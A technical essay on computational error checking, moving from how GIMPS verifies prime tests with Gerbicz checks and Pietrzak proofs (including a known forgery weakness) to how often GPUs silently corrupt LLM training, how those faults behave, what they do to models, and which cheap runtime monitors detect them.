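At first, GIMPS kept double-checking PRP results because the Gerbicz check could not rule out software bugs or forged results. For example, if a faulty program started from 5 instead of 3, every squaring could be correct and the check would pass. For a prime M, the run would then end at 25 instead of 9, and the program would report the prime as composite. Forgery was possible because the check runs on the volunteer's own computer, so GIMPS could not tell whether a reported residue came from a real test or was made up.

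A method by the cryptographer Krzysztof Pietrzak deals with both problems at much lower cost. The volunteer claims that T squarings lead from x to y. Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, in *Certifying Giant Nonprimes*, outline how a verifier can check this without doing all T squarings:

1. The volunteer supplies the midpoint z, the value after T/2 squarings. The claim now has two halves, from x to z and from z to y.
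2. The verifier picks a random number r and merges the halves into one claim, that T/2 squarings lead from x^r × z to z^r × y.
3. The two sides repeat this on the merged claim, which is half as long as the original, until the remaining chain is short enough for the verifier to calculate.

In the example modulo 127, squaring 3 four times gives 71, with 81 at the midpoint. If r is 3, the merged claim starts at 3³ × 81, which reduces to 28, and ends at 81³ × 71, which reduces to 103. Squaring 28 twice gives 103, so the verifier accepts the claim. If the volunteer had claimed 113 instead of 71, the merged claim would have ended at 121, and the verifier would have rejected it.

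The random r prevents cheating. The Gerbicz check doesn't need it because hardware errors aren't deliberate, but a forger who knew r in advance could pick a wrong midpoint and then compute a false final value to match. In practice, as Li and Gallot describe, the program derives each r from a hash of the values it has already committed to. A hash is a kind of checksum whose result nobody can control. The volunteer can therefore send the whole proof as one file, without exchanging messages with the verifier.

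Eight halvings leave the verifier with 1/256 of the squarings, or about 0.4 percent. This is consistent with the less than 0.5 percent that GIMPS reported when it released the proofs in September 2020. The volunteer's computer must store 256 intermediate values on disk to produce such a proof, about 3 gigabytes for an exponent of 100 million, but it doesn't have to repeat the squarings.

Testing a number used to take two full runs. With a Gerbicz check and a verified proof, it takes only a little more computation than one run, so GIMPS expected its throughput to nearly double eventually. In April 2021 its server stopped handing out first-time Lucas-Lehmer tests. But the proofs don't help with tests that volunteers ran before the change, so the backlog of double-checks remained.

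Hoffmann and colleagues show that a malicious volunteer can get a false proof accepted, although GIMPS describes the proofs as impossible to fake. The attack uses a number such as −1, whose square is 1. The volunteer runs the test honestly, then reverses the signs of the midpoint and the final value. Whenever r is odd, the reversed signs cancel in the merged claim, which is then true. In the example, the volunteer would send 46 and 56 instead of 81 and 71. With r = 3, the merged claim is that squaring 99 twice gives 103, which is true.

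Hoffmann and colleagues worked out the attack for Proth primes, which have the form k × 2^n + 1, and designed a stronger proof for them. They report that GIMPS and PrimeGrid knew about the weakness and used the proofs more or less as a checksum against hardware errors. The weakness hardly matters for that purpose, since a random fault has almost no chance of reversing exactly the right signs. The attack also requires running the whole test first, so it doesn't help a volunteer who wants to skip the work. It would mainly help a saboteur who wanted GIMPS to miss a prime.

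### GIMPS on AI accelerators

GIMPS now runs on the same chips that train AI models. GIMPS (2024) announced that Luke Durant, a former NVIDIA employee, had found the record prime with thousands of rented server GPUs in 17 countries. It was the first prime that GIMPS had found with a PRP test. An NVIDIA A100 in Dublin reported the number as a probable prime on 11 October 2024, and an H100 in San Antonio confirmed it with a Lucas-Lehmer test the next day. Volunteers then repeated the test with several other programs, as is usual for a new prime.

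These chips have shortened the work from weeks to hours. In 2026 timings from *PRPLL NTT now supports both CUDA and OpenCL*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, one squaring for the record exponent takes about 182 microseconds on an H100 and 332 on an A100, so a full test takes about 7 hours on the H100 and 12.5 on the A100. Redoing a million squarings after a failed check takes about three minutes on the H100.

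A count of failed Gerbicz checks on these GPUs would be a useful measure of how often they miscalculate. It would also replace the old error rates, because the program now repairs most errors during the run and comparing final residues no longer reveals them. GIMPS does not appear to have published such a count, but it could probably compile one because GpuOwl reports the number of failed checks with its results. Preda says the check catches many errors from overheated or bad video memory and from GPUs running at too low a voltage, but he gives no numbers.

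Even a published count of failed checks would include more than hardware faults. Preda says software bugs and imprecise FFTs also make the check fail, so GIMPS would first have to separate those cases, for example by seeing whether the failure recurs at the same point. The tests also use different parts of the chip from AI training. GpuOwl calculated mainly with 64-bit floating-point numbers, and in 2024 Preda said it did not use the GPUs' matrix-multiplication units, which do most of the arithmetic in training. An H100 with a defect in one of those units could therefore pass every Gerbicz check and still corrupt a training run.

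## How often do accelerators corrupt training, and how do the faults behave?

The most complete count so far comes from ByteDance. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes checks that ran inside the company's training jobs for 35 million GPU-hours and found 18 incidents of silent data corruption (SDC) on 13 GPUs. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every 220 years for a single GPU and one every eight days for a cluster of 10,000. Only three of the 18 incidents led to a visible failure, such as a NaN in the loss.

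Meta and Google have also published figures, but each figure measures something different, and only Meta's count for Llama 3 can be converted to the same unit.

### What the published figures count

ByteDance's 18 incidents are a minimum, because some of the checks examined only a sample of the operations to save time. None covered calculations outside the model's main layers, where engineers later found one more faulty GPU by other means. The count also depends on how quickly operators remove a faulty GPU, because one that stays in the cluster will cause more incidents.

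Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues plausibly attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs, but if the rate were constant, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about one time in ten.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, six of them with SDC as the suspected cause. That is one per 3.5 million GPU-hours, about half of ByteDance's overall rate. However, Meta counted only errors that stopped the job, so it is fairer to compare its rate with that of ByteDance's three visible failures, one per 12 million GPU-hours. Meta's rate was about three times as high, though with counts of six and three the difference could be due to chance. At ByteDance's overall rate, a run the size of Meta's would have had about 11 incidents,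 so Meta may have had several that nobody noticed.

Google's estimate of one event every week or two, from its report *Gemini* (2023), is an expectation, not a count of events. Google doesn't give the number of chips, but says the largest model ran on several pods of 4,096 TPUs each. A pod accumulates 0.7 to 1.4 million chip-hours in one to two weeks, so a run on two pods would have one event per 1.4 to 2.8 million chip-hours. The estimate is compatible with ByteDance's rate but can't confirm it.

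According to a newer Google report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the company repeated about 0.25 percent of training steps because their metrics looked suspicious, and 6 percent of those repetitions revealed a real hardware error. That is about 0.015 percent of all steps, or one in 6,700. At that rate, a run of 230,000 steps, like the DeepSeek example above, would have about 35 corrupted steps. The report doesn't say how long a step took or how many chips were responsible. One defective chip could have corrupted several steps in the few minutes Google needed to find it. The figure leaves out errors in steps whose metrics looked normal, because Google didn't repeat those steps.

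Meta estimated in 2025 that SDC affects about one device in a thousand. Historically, soft errors, such as bit flips caused by cosmic rays, had affected about one in a million. Neither figure specifies a time period. If ByteDance's 35 million GPU-hours all came from the same 10,000 GPUs, the deployment would have lasted nearly five months, and 1.3 GPUs per thousand would have been faulty. That is close to Meta's figure, but the match depends on the assumed cluster size. With 20,000 GPUs, the rate would be 0.65 per thousand.

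*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports 6,096 "implicit" failures in three months: 5,506 jobs that hung, 442 slowdowns, and 148 failures involving NaN values, which can also come from bad data or a software bug. Zheng and colleagues quote the total alongside Meta's and Google's figures for SDC, so it is easy to mistake for a count of SDC. The paper's data on 19 of ByteDance's largest jobs are more useful. In those jobs, 1.23 percent of failures remained unexplained until the last stage of diagnosis, which ByteDance keeps for suspected SDC and other unknown faults. SDC's share of the Llama 3 interruptions was similar, at 1.4 percent.

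| Source | What it counts | Chip-hours per event | Interval on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues | Confirmed incidents | 1.9 million | 8 days |
| Lei and colleagues | Faulty GPUs | 2.7 million | 11 days |
| Lei and colleagues | Incidents with a visible failure | 12 million | 49 days |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* | Interruptions attributed to SDC | 3.5 million | 15 days |
| *Gemini* | Expected events | 0.7 to 1.4 million per pod used | Unknown |
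| *Gemini 2.5* | Corrupted steps | Unknown | Unknown |
| Meta | Faulty devices | No period given | Unknown |

Because the count is only 18, the true rate at ByteDance could be anywhere from one incident per 1.2 million GPU-hours to one per 3.3 million, assuming incidents occur independently. On 10,000 GPUs, that is one every 5 to 14 days. On 100,000 GPUs, the central estimate would be one every 19 hours.

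### When and where the faults appear

Zheng and colleagues describe the faults in the most detail. Ten of their 23 defective GPUs had failed offline tests that used real training workloads, and the other 13 had disrupted live training jobs.

A quarter of the faults appeared during burn-in, the period of heavy testing before a GPU enters service. Another quarter appeared in the first two months of service, a further tenth within six months, and 40 percent only after about a year. Zheng and colleagues conclude that ageing is the main cause. The better evidence for this is that a GPU's error rate usually rose once it had begun to make errors. The dates alone don't prove it, because a rare fault could be present from the start and take a year to do noticeable damage.

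Tyagi and colleagues note that training pushes chips close to their limits, which can trigger faults at weak spots that the manufacturer's stress tests would miss.

The faults also occurred in many different operations. A GPU runs a small program called a kernel for each operation, such as multiplying two matrices or computing an average. Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in training, but it was the first kernel to fail on only four of the 23 GPUs. Another four first failed in a kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network. Three first failed in attention, which relates the tokens of a text to each other. The remaining 12 first failed in one of six other kernels, including one that rescales activations and one that computes averages.

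Zheng and colleagues then tested different number formats on the four GPUs with faulty matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results in bfloat16 and in float16, another 16-bit format. The errors occurred mainly in float32 and in 64-bit arithmetic, and two of the GPUs also failed in two further formats. Zheng and colleagues suggest that high-precision circuits are larger and so have more places where a defect can occur. Such faults can still affect training, because it uses float32 for sensitive steps such as updating the weights. Three of the four GPUs failed in 64-bit arithmetic, the format that GpuOwl mainly uses, so a GIMPS test might well have detected their faults.

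A defective GPU may make errors only on certain numbers. In another experiment, three defective GPUs multiplied matrices whose entries came from different ranges. In float32, two of them made errors in every range, while the third did so only within certain bands of values. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU got every result wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, which an operator would probably notice. Another was wrong less than 1 percent of the time. Some errors were huge, but one GPU's float32 results were off by less than 0.001 on average, and later calculations can easily absorb an error that small.

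Lei and colleagues found the same irregular behaviour. They trained a small language model 50 times on one faulty GPU with identical settings, and only one run diverged. They traced the error to a matrix multiplication and repeated that multiplication 920,000 times. A number that should have been −8.58 × 10²⁰ occasionally came out as nearly zero, as a large number with the wrong sign, or as infinity. When they scaled the input matrices up or down, the errors occurred only in certain ranges.

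Zheng and colleagues measured each device's occurrence rate, the share of replays of one workload in which the device gives a wrong result. The rates ranged from 100 percent down to 10⁻⁶ percent, or one replay in 100 million. The lowest rates must come from repeating short pieces of a calculation, since 100 million replays of even one second each would take more than three years. Neither ECC counts nor temperature readings distinguished these GPUs from healthy ones.

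### A faulty matrix unit and a flipped bit

In one case Lei and colleagues traced the fault to a single part of the chip. A matrix multiplication produced a table of 768 by 2,048 numbers, and the wrong ones lay at regular intervals, mostly in groups of four neighbours. A GPU divides the table among many execution units, so they added an instruction that recorded which unit had calculated each wrong number, and it was always unit 94. The errors came only from the unit's matrix circuits, and its ordinary arithmetic circuits handled the same inputs correctly. The faulty instruction took bfloat16 inputs, so that format isn't necessarily safe, even though Zheng and colleagues' four GPUs made no errors with it. The vendor's diagnostic tests missed the fault.

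In another case, the program stored a float32 number in GPU memory during the forward pass and read it back in the backward pass with one bit changed. It was probably the lowest exponent bit, which would have doubled the number. ECC is supposed to repair a single flipped bit, but here it neither repaired the bit nor raised an alarm. Lei and colleagues suspect that ECC failed, though a bit that flipped on its way to memory, before the hardware computed the check bits, would have looked the same. Either way, the case conflicts with the view of Zheng and colleagues that memory is not a source of SDC at ByteDance because ECC protects it.

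### Were there really no transient faults?

Lei and colleagues detected 18 incidents and could reproduce all of them on the affected GPUs, although the next error took anywhere from seconds to days to appear. They conclude that defective devices caused all 18, rather than transient faults. That conclusion depends on how well their method detects transient faults.

In principle, the method can detect errors caused by cosmic rays. The checks confirm an error by comparing two calculations of the same thing, and if a cosmic ray disturbs only one of them, the results will differ. A defect that gives the same wrong answer both times is harder to catch. That may partly explain why, in every incident Lei and colleagues detected, the same program failed on some occasions and not on others.

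Sampling is less likely to catch a transient fault than a defective device. A check that examines one operation in ten has a 10 percent chance of catching a one-off error, but an 88 percent chance of catching at least one of 20 errors from a defective device. *TrainSDC* also assumes that a transient arithmetic error leaves no lasting state behind, so under its fault model there is nothing to examine afterwards.

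A transient fault could also pass for a false alarm. Besides the confirmed incidents, ByteDance's system issued 21 weaker warnings about unusual values. Eleven came from GPUs with reproducible faults, and six came from a single suspicious GPU whose fault no offline tool could reproduce. Three came from different GPUs early in training, when a model's values are often unusual, and Lei and colleagues attribute these to a weakness in the check. They may be right, but a transient fault would also produce a single warning that nobody can reproduce.

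Even if none of the warnings was a transient fault, 18 incidents are too few to rule such faults out. If 15 percent of detectable incidents were transient, a sample of 18 would still contain none about one time in twenty. Meta reports SDC at a thousand times the historical level of soft errors, which suggests that the true share is much lower. Defective devices therefore probably cause most SDC in training, but nobody has measured how many transient errors also occur.

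A lasting fault can also look like a transient one. After a diagnostic tool flagged a GPU for a memory fault, Lei and colleagues restarted the GPU, and immediately afterwards it passed every offline test. A month later the errors returned, and the tool reported the same fault. An engineer who had tested the GPU only after the restart would have concluded that the first error was transient.

### Why stress tests miss most of these devices

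The usual way to check a device for defects is to take it out of service, run it under heavy load and compare its results with known correct ones. Prime95's torture test is a well-known example. Its guide, *Stress Testing Your Computer*, recommends running the test for 6 to 24 hours. Most flaky machines fail within minutes, according to the guide, but some have failed only after several hours or even several weeks.

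The torture test has the advantage of doing the same kind of calculation as the GIMPS search. Standard GPU tests resemble training much less closely. GPU-Burn, for instance, mainly repeats large matrix multiplications, while a training job runs many different kernels on constantly changing data.

Estimates of these tests' coverage, the share of known defective devices they detect, differ widely. Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostic tests on eight GPUs with known faults and detected two of them. Zheng and colleagues report 30 percent for hardware diagnostic tools and 20 percent for GPU-Burn. A third tool, PEPPA-X, reached 37.5 percent by searching for inputs especially likely to expose an error. Lei and colleagues also cite a much higher figure of about 70 percent from earlier work by Wan and colleagues at the same company.

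Much of the gap probably comes from which GPUs were tested. Lei and colleagues point out that their eight GPUs had passed strict offline tests before entering the training cluster. Suppose a test finds 70 of 100 defective GPUs and the other 30 go into service. If the same test then finds a quarter of those 30, its coverage is 70 percent for the original group and 25 percent for the defective GPUs in the cluster. Most of the faults in Zheng and colleagues' study also appeared after the GPUs had entered service, which would lower their figures in the same way.

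Small samples add to the spread, since two out of eight is compatible with a true coverage between 3 and 65 percent. All these figures may also be too high, because they leave out defective GPUs that no method has found.

Rare errors are one reason why the tests miss so much. If a device gives a wrong result with probability p in each trial, the chance that N trials expose it is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a fault appears in each trial with probability p, a test needs about 3/p trials for a 95 percent chance of catching it. That is 300 trials if p is 1 percent, but 300 million at the lowest occurrence rate that Zheng and colleagues found, which would take three and a half days at 1,000 trials a second. This assumes that the test includes the kernel and the values that trigger the fault. Otherwise p is 0, and a longer test won't help.

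Haque and Pande (2009), in *Hard Data on Soft Errors*, tested more than 20,000 graphics cards that volunteers were using to run molecular simulations for Folding@home. The tests mainly targeted the cards' memory, which had no ECC. Among the cards that completed at least 300,000 rounds of tests, about two thirds made at least one error. A typical card in this group failed about one round in 50,000. Since a round usually took 1 to 5 seconds, such a card would run for 14 to 70 hours between errors, and a test of a few hours would usually have missed the problem.

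The choice of test data also mattered. Haque and Pande overclocked one card's memory to cause errors. Tests that filled the memory with a single repeated value never found any errors. The most sensitive test wrote one pattern to every twentieth location and its opposite everywhere else, and found errors at lower speeds than the others.

These error rates don't apply to today's accelerators, which have ECC. Even within the survey, the newer generation of cards had about a tenth of the older generation's error rate, and nine cards that Haque and Pande tested under controlled conditions made no errors. But individual cards in the survey also differed widely, much as ByteDance's GPUs did. A third of the cards never failed, while about 2 percent failed so often that they were probably defective.

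Long tests take a lot of time away from training. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to find the machines causing an error that affected only certain data types. A cluster that had an incident every eight days and stopped for eight hours each time would lose about 4 percent of its working time.

Many faults appear months after deployment, so a single test beforehand isn't enough either. Meta therefore uses Fleetscanner to test its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, during maintenance. A second tool, Ripple, runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet within days. With Fleetscanner alone, a device that became defective at a random moment would stay in service for three to four weeks on average before its next test, and longer if that test missed the fault.

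## What does an undetected error do to a model in training?

One wrong squaring makes the residue of a Lucas-Lehmer test useless, however small the error. But in training, later steps can make up for a wrong update, because many different sets of weights give about the same loss and each step computes a new gradient from the current weights. An error can also leave the model slightly worse without anyone noticing, or make training collapse.

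### Training on machines known to be defective

Most experiments on this subject put artificial errors into healthy hardware. Ma and colleagues instead obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's stress tests because of silent errors. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained the same model on both, using the same data and a compiler that fixes the order of all operations. The healthy machines all gave identical results, so any difference within a pair came from the defective machine.

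Errors compound, so Ma and colleagues used two methods to keep the defective machine synchronized with a healthy one. To measure errors within a training step, they compared the machines' results after every attention and feed-forward block (the two main parts of each layer), then overwrote the defective machine's values with the healthy one's. To measure the error in a whole gradient, they let both machines finish the step, then copied the healthy machine's weights to the defective one. Finally, they trained without corrections to see how the errors accumulated.

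Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in the block-by-block comparison. On ten of them, fewer than 2 values in 10,000 were wrong on average, while on the worst machine 2.9 percent of the attention results in the forward pass were wrong. At the worst moment on one machine, values in the backward pass were off by an average of nearly ten trillion times the correct value, though a ratio can also be this large because the correct value is close to zero.

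The gradients changed much less. A gradient's overall size is usually measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The largest error in any step on any machine had a norm 5.1 percent of the correct gradient's, and on 12 of the 15 machines the error never exceeded 2 percent.

Ma and colleagues trained a model of about 8 billion parameters for 2,500 steps without correcting the errors. The loss curves on the defective machines looked the same as on the healthy one, but the weights drifted steadily away from the healthy machine's. One machine made no errors until about step 450, and its weights began to drift only then. The speed of the drift was similar on most machines, although some had made errors millions of times as often as others in the block-by-block comparison. An error therefore seems to start the drift, which training then amplifies even without further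 errors.

Worse performance is better evidence that a model is damaged than drift in its weights, because a harmless change, such as shuffling the training data differently, also leads to different weights.

### Ninety fine-tuned models, two of them ruined

Ma and colleagues took a trained language model, Mistral 7B, and fine-tuned it, meaning they trained it further, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They did this for each set on each of 15 defective machines, making 90 runs. In 28 runs, the model gave the same answers to the test questions as the one fine-tuned on a healthy machine, so the defective machine may have made no errors.

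Most of the other models gave some different answers but had similar accuracy. For comparison, Ma and colleagues shuffled the data differently on a healthy machine, and they report that the defective machines changed no more answers than the reshuffling did. Their full results show an exception on the ScienceQA task, where reshuffling changed 14.6 percent of the answers and six defective machines changed more, up to 21.5 percent. But all six models scored higher than the healthy machine's original model, so there is no sign that the extra changes did harm.

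The two ruined models came from the same defective machine. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension task, the healthy machine's model answered 91 percent of the questions correctly, while the defective machine's model answered none correctly. The model scored 56 percent before fine-tuning, so the ruined one had probably stopped producing usable answers. The defective machine's model for RACE, another reading task, also scored zero, but its models for the other four tasks had normal accuracy.

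Timing seems to explain the CosmosQA result. The loss jumped suddenly on three of the machines, and on all three it came back down after jumps in the middle of the run. The machine with the ruined model had another jump near the end, with too few steps left to recover.

In these experiments, a single defective machine computed the entire model. In a large training run with 1,000 data-parallel groups, an error of 5 percent in one group's gradient would shrink to roughly 0.005 percent of the average. But large runs also have more steps. The DeepSeek run mentioned earlier took 230,000, about 90 times as many as the 2,500 here, which leaves far more time for a rare but severe error to occur.

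The measurements also changed how often errors occurred. Comparing results after every block slowed the machines down, and one machine that made errors at every step without these comparisons rarely made them with the comparisons running. The measured error frequencies within a step are therefore probably too low.

### Errors do more harm when training is unstable

Three of the four researchers later examined how training settings affect the damage, using 12 defective machines and a smaller model. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. At a moderate rate, the worst machine's final loss was only 0.17 percent above the healthy machine's. At ten times that rate, five machines did clearly worse than the healthy one, and on one machine training diverged, meaning the loss rose and did not recover.

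The higher learning rate also gave the healthy machine its best result, so developers can't just choose a lower one to avoid the problem. Training was most vulnerable early on. When the researchers started the defective machines from a healthy checkpoint at step 2,000, with the same high learning rate, the worst final loss was only 0.05 percent above normal.

The effect also depended on model size. One machine made no errors with the standard model and trained a wider one normally, but produced NaNs with a still wider model. Skipping the steps with NaNs didn't prevent the run from diverging after about 1,500 steps. The gradients had been growing before the first NaN appeared, so removing the NaNs didn't fix the underlying problem.

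The researchers also tried limiting the size of each entry in the gradient. A fixed limit strict enough to prevent divergence raised the healthy machine's loss by 2.2 percent, a large increase to accept for protection against an error that may never occur. A limit based on each weight's recent gradients also prevented divergence and raised the healthy machine's loss by at most 0.6 percent. Neither limit prevented the NaNs.

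### Which bits and calculations are sensitive

Researchers can't choose where an error occurs on a defective machine. For *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) therefore flipped selected bits on a healthy GPU while it trained small versions of Meta's LLaMA models. Their tool changed an input just before a matrix-multiplication instruction and restored it just afterwards, so that the error spread only through the result.

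They first tested flipping each bit position in a model of 60 million parameters, injecting errors in one step out of ten on average. Flipping the sign bit or a fraction bit had no noticeable effect on the loss after 1,000 steps. In bfloat16, flipping the exponent bits worth 8 or 16 raised the loss, and flipping any of the three higher exponent bits produced NaNs.

They then injected the errors into individual kernels, five in the forward pass and ten in the backward pass. Errors in every kernel made the weights drift, but the final loss rose almost only when the errors were in the backward pass. Those errors could increase the gradient norm from about 2 to as much as 10¹⁹, or to infinity. Errors in the forward pass sometimes made the loss jump, but it immediately returned to normal.

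*TrainSDC* links the backward pass's high sensitivity to the small size of most gradients. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 makes a number larger, and flipping it from 1 to 0 makes it smaller. Small numbers tend to have zeros in the exponent bits that matter, so a flip is more likely to enlarge a gradient than shrink it. An oversized gradient can change the weights far too much, while one that is too small only loses its influence on that step.

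The same experiments found that errors in the forward pass can also do lasting damage. Attention uses two sets of numbers, queries and keys, to set how much each token draws on the others. When *TrainSDC* corrupted these, the loss changed little at first but ended up further from normal than after errors elsewhere in the forward pass. Errors in most other parts caused larger jumps in the loss that later faded, so the size of the first jump is a poor guide to the eventual damage.

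This doesn't necessarily contradict Altenbernd and colleagues. *TrainSDC* corrupted 100,000 values at a time and could measure much smaller effects, because the final losses of its error-free runs differed by less than 0.0005. In the Berlin experiments, the normal spread between runs was about 0.006, enough to hide slight damage caused by errors in the forward pass.

### How gradient clipping helps and how it fails

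Most developers use gradient clipping, which scales down the whole gradient when its norm exceeds a limit, typically 1. This keeps one huge value from changing the weights too much. When Altenbernd and colleagues switched clipping off, a single corrupted gradient could permanently stop training. The optimizer divides each update by the square root of a running average of squared gradients, and once that average became infinite, the updates became zero.

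If the gradient's norm is infinite, clipping multiplies the gradient by the limit divided by infinity, which is zero. The optimizer then moves the weights only in the direction left over from earlier steps. In a data-parallel run, one chip could therefore erase a step's work by thousands of others. Altenbernd and colleagues infer this from the formula, since they used only one GPU.

Frequent errors do harm even with clipping. For one sensitive combination of kernel and bit, errors in every step raised the final loss from 4.30 to 7.38, and errors in one step out of ten raised it to 4.77. At one in a hundred, the loss was 4.33. At one in a thousand, it was normal, but these runs lasted only 1,000 steps, so that rate amounts to about one error per run.

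### Repeating a single step

Altenbernd and colleagues also built a detector for harmful updates. It divides the weights into groups, calculates the typical size of the update in each group, and takes the largest. Call this number R. If R suddenly changes while the norm of the gradient rises, the detector flags the step. The condition is

ΔR > μ / (α × √ΔG)

Here ΔR is the change in R since the previous step, ΔG is the rise in the gradient norm before clipping, and μ is the average change in R during the first part of training. The sensitivity α was 0.05. If the norm rises by 4, the detector flags a change in R of more than ten times the average. If the norm rises by 100, a change of twice the average is enough. The detector always flags an infinite or NaN norm.

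The program then repeats the flagged step from the same weights and data, much as Prime95 goes back to a save file. To test this, Altenbernd and colleagues trained models of three sizes for 10,000 steps. About every 100 steps, they injected a fault into the two backward kernels where errors did the most damage. Each fault lasted one to five steps. The table gives the final losses.

| Model size | No faults | Faults, no repetition | Faults, flagged steps repeated |
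|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 3.50 | 3.61 | 3.50 |
| 350 million parameters | 3.25 | 3.37 | 3.25 |
| 1.3 billion parameters | 3.26 | 3.34 | 3.26 |

When the flagged steps were not repeated, the models ended 3,000 to 4,000 steps of progress behind an error-free run, or about 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating those steps eliminated the gap.

The test favoured the method because the researchers switched off the faults during repetition. This models a transient fault well, but a defective device could repeat the error or make a new one. The detector also misses any error that doesn't raise the gradient norm, however much it changes the updates. These probably include many of the quiet errors in queries and keys that *TrainSDC* found to be the most persistent.

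Detection slowed training by about 1 percent or less. Over 10,000 steps, that adds the time of at most about 100 steps, so the detector would save as much time as it adds if it caught about three such faults. Google's figure for Gemini 2.5 corresponds to about 1.5 corrupted steps per 10,000, and many of those were probably milder. At that error rate, saving lost progress is therefore a weak reason to use the detector, and preventing a rare collapse is a better one.

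### Loss spikes that come and go

In production, engineers don't know at the outset that an error has occurred. Zheng and colleagues describe a case at ByteDance in which a training run's loss spiked. The engineers restarted from the same checkpoint and saw a similar spike, which suggested a problem with the software or the data. But the third and fourth runs went normally. In all, six of ten runs had spikes, and the later spikes came at different steps from the first two.

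A software bug would normally cause a failure at the same point each time, so the engineers began to suspect the hardware. They stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed that a GPU was defective. If they had done only three runs, they might well have concluded that the problem had gone away.

Large errors can also be hard to see in the loss. In another test, Zheng and colleagues changed 10 percent of the values in the model's calculations, by 1 percent in one run and by 10 percent in another. The difference in loss was below 5 percent at first and became harder to see as training continued. On defective GPUs, the first wrong values appeared well before any difference in the loss, so engineers who see a spike can't tell from the loss alone which earlier checkpoint is uncorrupted.

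The cost of this uncertainty rises steeply as errors become rarer. Zheng and colleagues estimated it from ByteDance's records of manual troubleshooting, as a share of the computing needed for the full training run:

| Chance of a visible error per step | Steps until one appears | Corrupted checkpoints | Retraining | Debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | About 1 | At most 1 | 0.011% | 0.029% |
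| 1% | About 100 | About 1 | 0.11% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 1 or more | 1.5% | 29% |
| 0.01% | About 10,000 | 10 or more | 1.5% | 290% |

In every row, debugging takes more computing than retraining. In the last row, finding one defective GPU takes nearly three times as much computing as training the model. The debugging figures assume that engineers repeat the software run until the error recurs, which nobody would do for that long. They are better read as a reason to find another method than as estimates of the computing engineers would actually use.

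### Can developers ignore rare errors?

Tyagi and colleagues accept the common view that training can tolerate occasional hardware errors when these are isolated transient faults, but not when they come from a defective device, which corrupts one step after another. The usual reasons for this view are that training is already noisy, clipping limits large gradients, and billions of correct calculations dilute a few wrong ones. In their 7,664 simulated training runs, models withstood infrequent faults, but faults in certain parts of the chip and with certain number formats made training diverge even at moderate rates.

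A rough calculation supports the tolerant view, at least on lost progress. By the earlier estimate, about 35 steps would be corrupted in a run of DeepSeek's length. Even if each one set training back by 40 steps, the most to expect from Altenbernd and colleagues' average, the total loss would be 1,400 steps, or 0.6 percent of the run. Most random errors should do less harm than faults aimed at the most sensitive kernels and bits.

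But an average is a poor guide to the rare severe cases. The defective machine that ruined two models had fine-tuned four others without trouble, and nothing about those four would have warned its operators. A developer can reasonably carry on after one small error, but leaving the device that caused it in the cluster is much riskier, especially since ByteDance's defective GPUs usually got worse with time.

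It is not known how such errors affect the behaviour of a finished frontier model. NVIDIA's *Silent Errors in Large Scale LLM Training*, a conference talk, describes the effect on large-scale training as "poorly understood". The experiments on defective machines used models of up to about 8 billion parameters, while the largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion. The experiments also measured mainly the loss and the accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Both are averages over many examples, so they could miss a change that affects only unusual inputs.

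Nobody has published a direct measurement of the effect, which would require training a frontier model twice, once on hardware known to be free of errors. The success of existing models is only indirect evidence. Llama 3 turned out well even though its run probably contained several unnoticed errors, but without an error-free copy, nobody can tell whether it could have been better.

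## Which conditions can be checked cheaply while training runs?

A training program can test several conditions while it runs, often using a few percent of the running time or less. The simplest tests use numbers the program already calculates, such as the loss, but miss most errors. Stricter tests check matrix products, part of the attention calculation and values that training computes twice. ByteDance combined them in AEGIS, the system that found the 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours.

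### Loss, gradients and optimizer state

Checking for NaNs takes the least computation. They spread through every later sum, so the program only has to check the loss and the gradient norm. Engineers also monitor both quantities for sudden jumps to catch other errors.

Loss spikes can have causes other than hardware errors. Pei, Lausen and Karypis (2025) found in *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption with Different Training Characteristics* that higher learning rates produced more loss spikes on the healthy machine as well. Altenbernd and colleagues saw small loss spikes after some of their injected faults and could not tell them from the spikes of normal training.

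The size of a jump also depends on the model. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* describes a machine with faulty arithmetic that drove the gradient norm of a whole run to about a million. The same machine had caused only subtle symptoms in earlier runs, where activations were smaller.

In 2023, He and colleagues proposed monitoring the optimizer's state instead. Their method sets mathematical bounds on the optimizer's running averages of past gradients and on the running variances that some networks keep in their normalization layers. If a value exceeds its bound, the program repeats the most recent steps. Most large language models keep no running variances, so only the bounds on gradient averages apply to them.

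A large error can affect those averages for thousands of steps. If the optimizer gives each new squared gradient a weight of 0.001, a common setting, a single gradient entry 1,000 times its usual size raises the average about a thousandfold. After 5,000 steps, the average is still nearly eight times its usual value. But an entry that is 5 percent too large raises the average by only 0.01 percent, which no bound could distinguish from normal variation.

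Zheng and colleagues tested these monitors on ByteDance's defective GPUs and on faults that they injected by changing numbers during training:

| What the monitor watches | Defective GPUs found | Injected faults found | Average delay | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 25% (with gradient norm) | 16% | 127 steps | 0% |
| Gradient norm | 25% (with loss) | 17% | 109 steps | 0% |
| Bounds on optimizer state | 50% | 33% | 25 steps | 1% |

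A fourth monitor, which looks for signs of trouble in software logs, found 17.5 percent of the defective GPUs.

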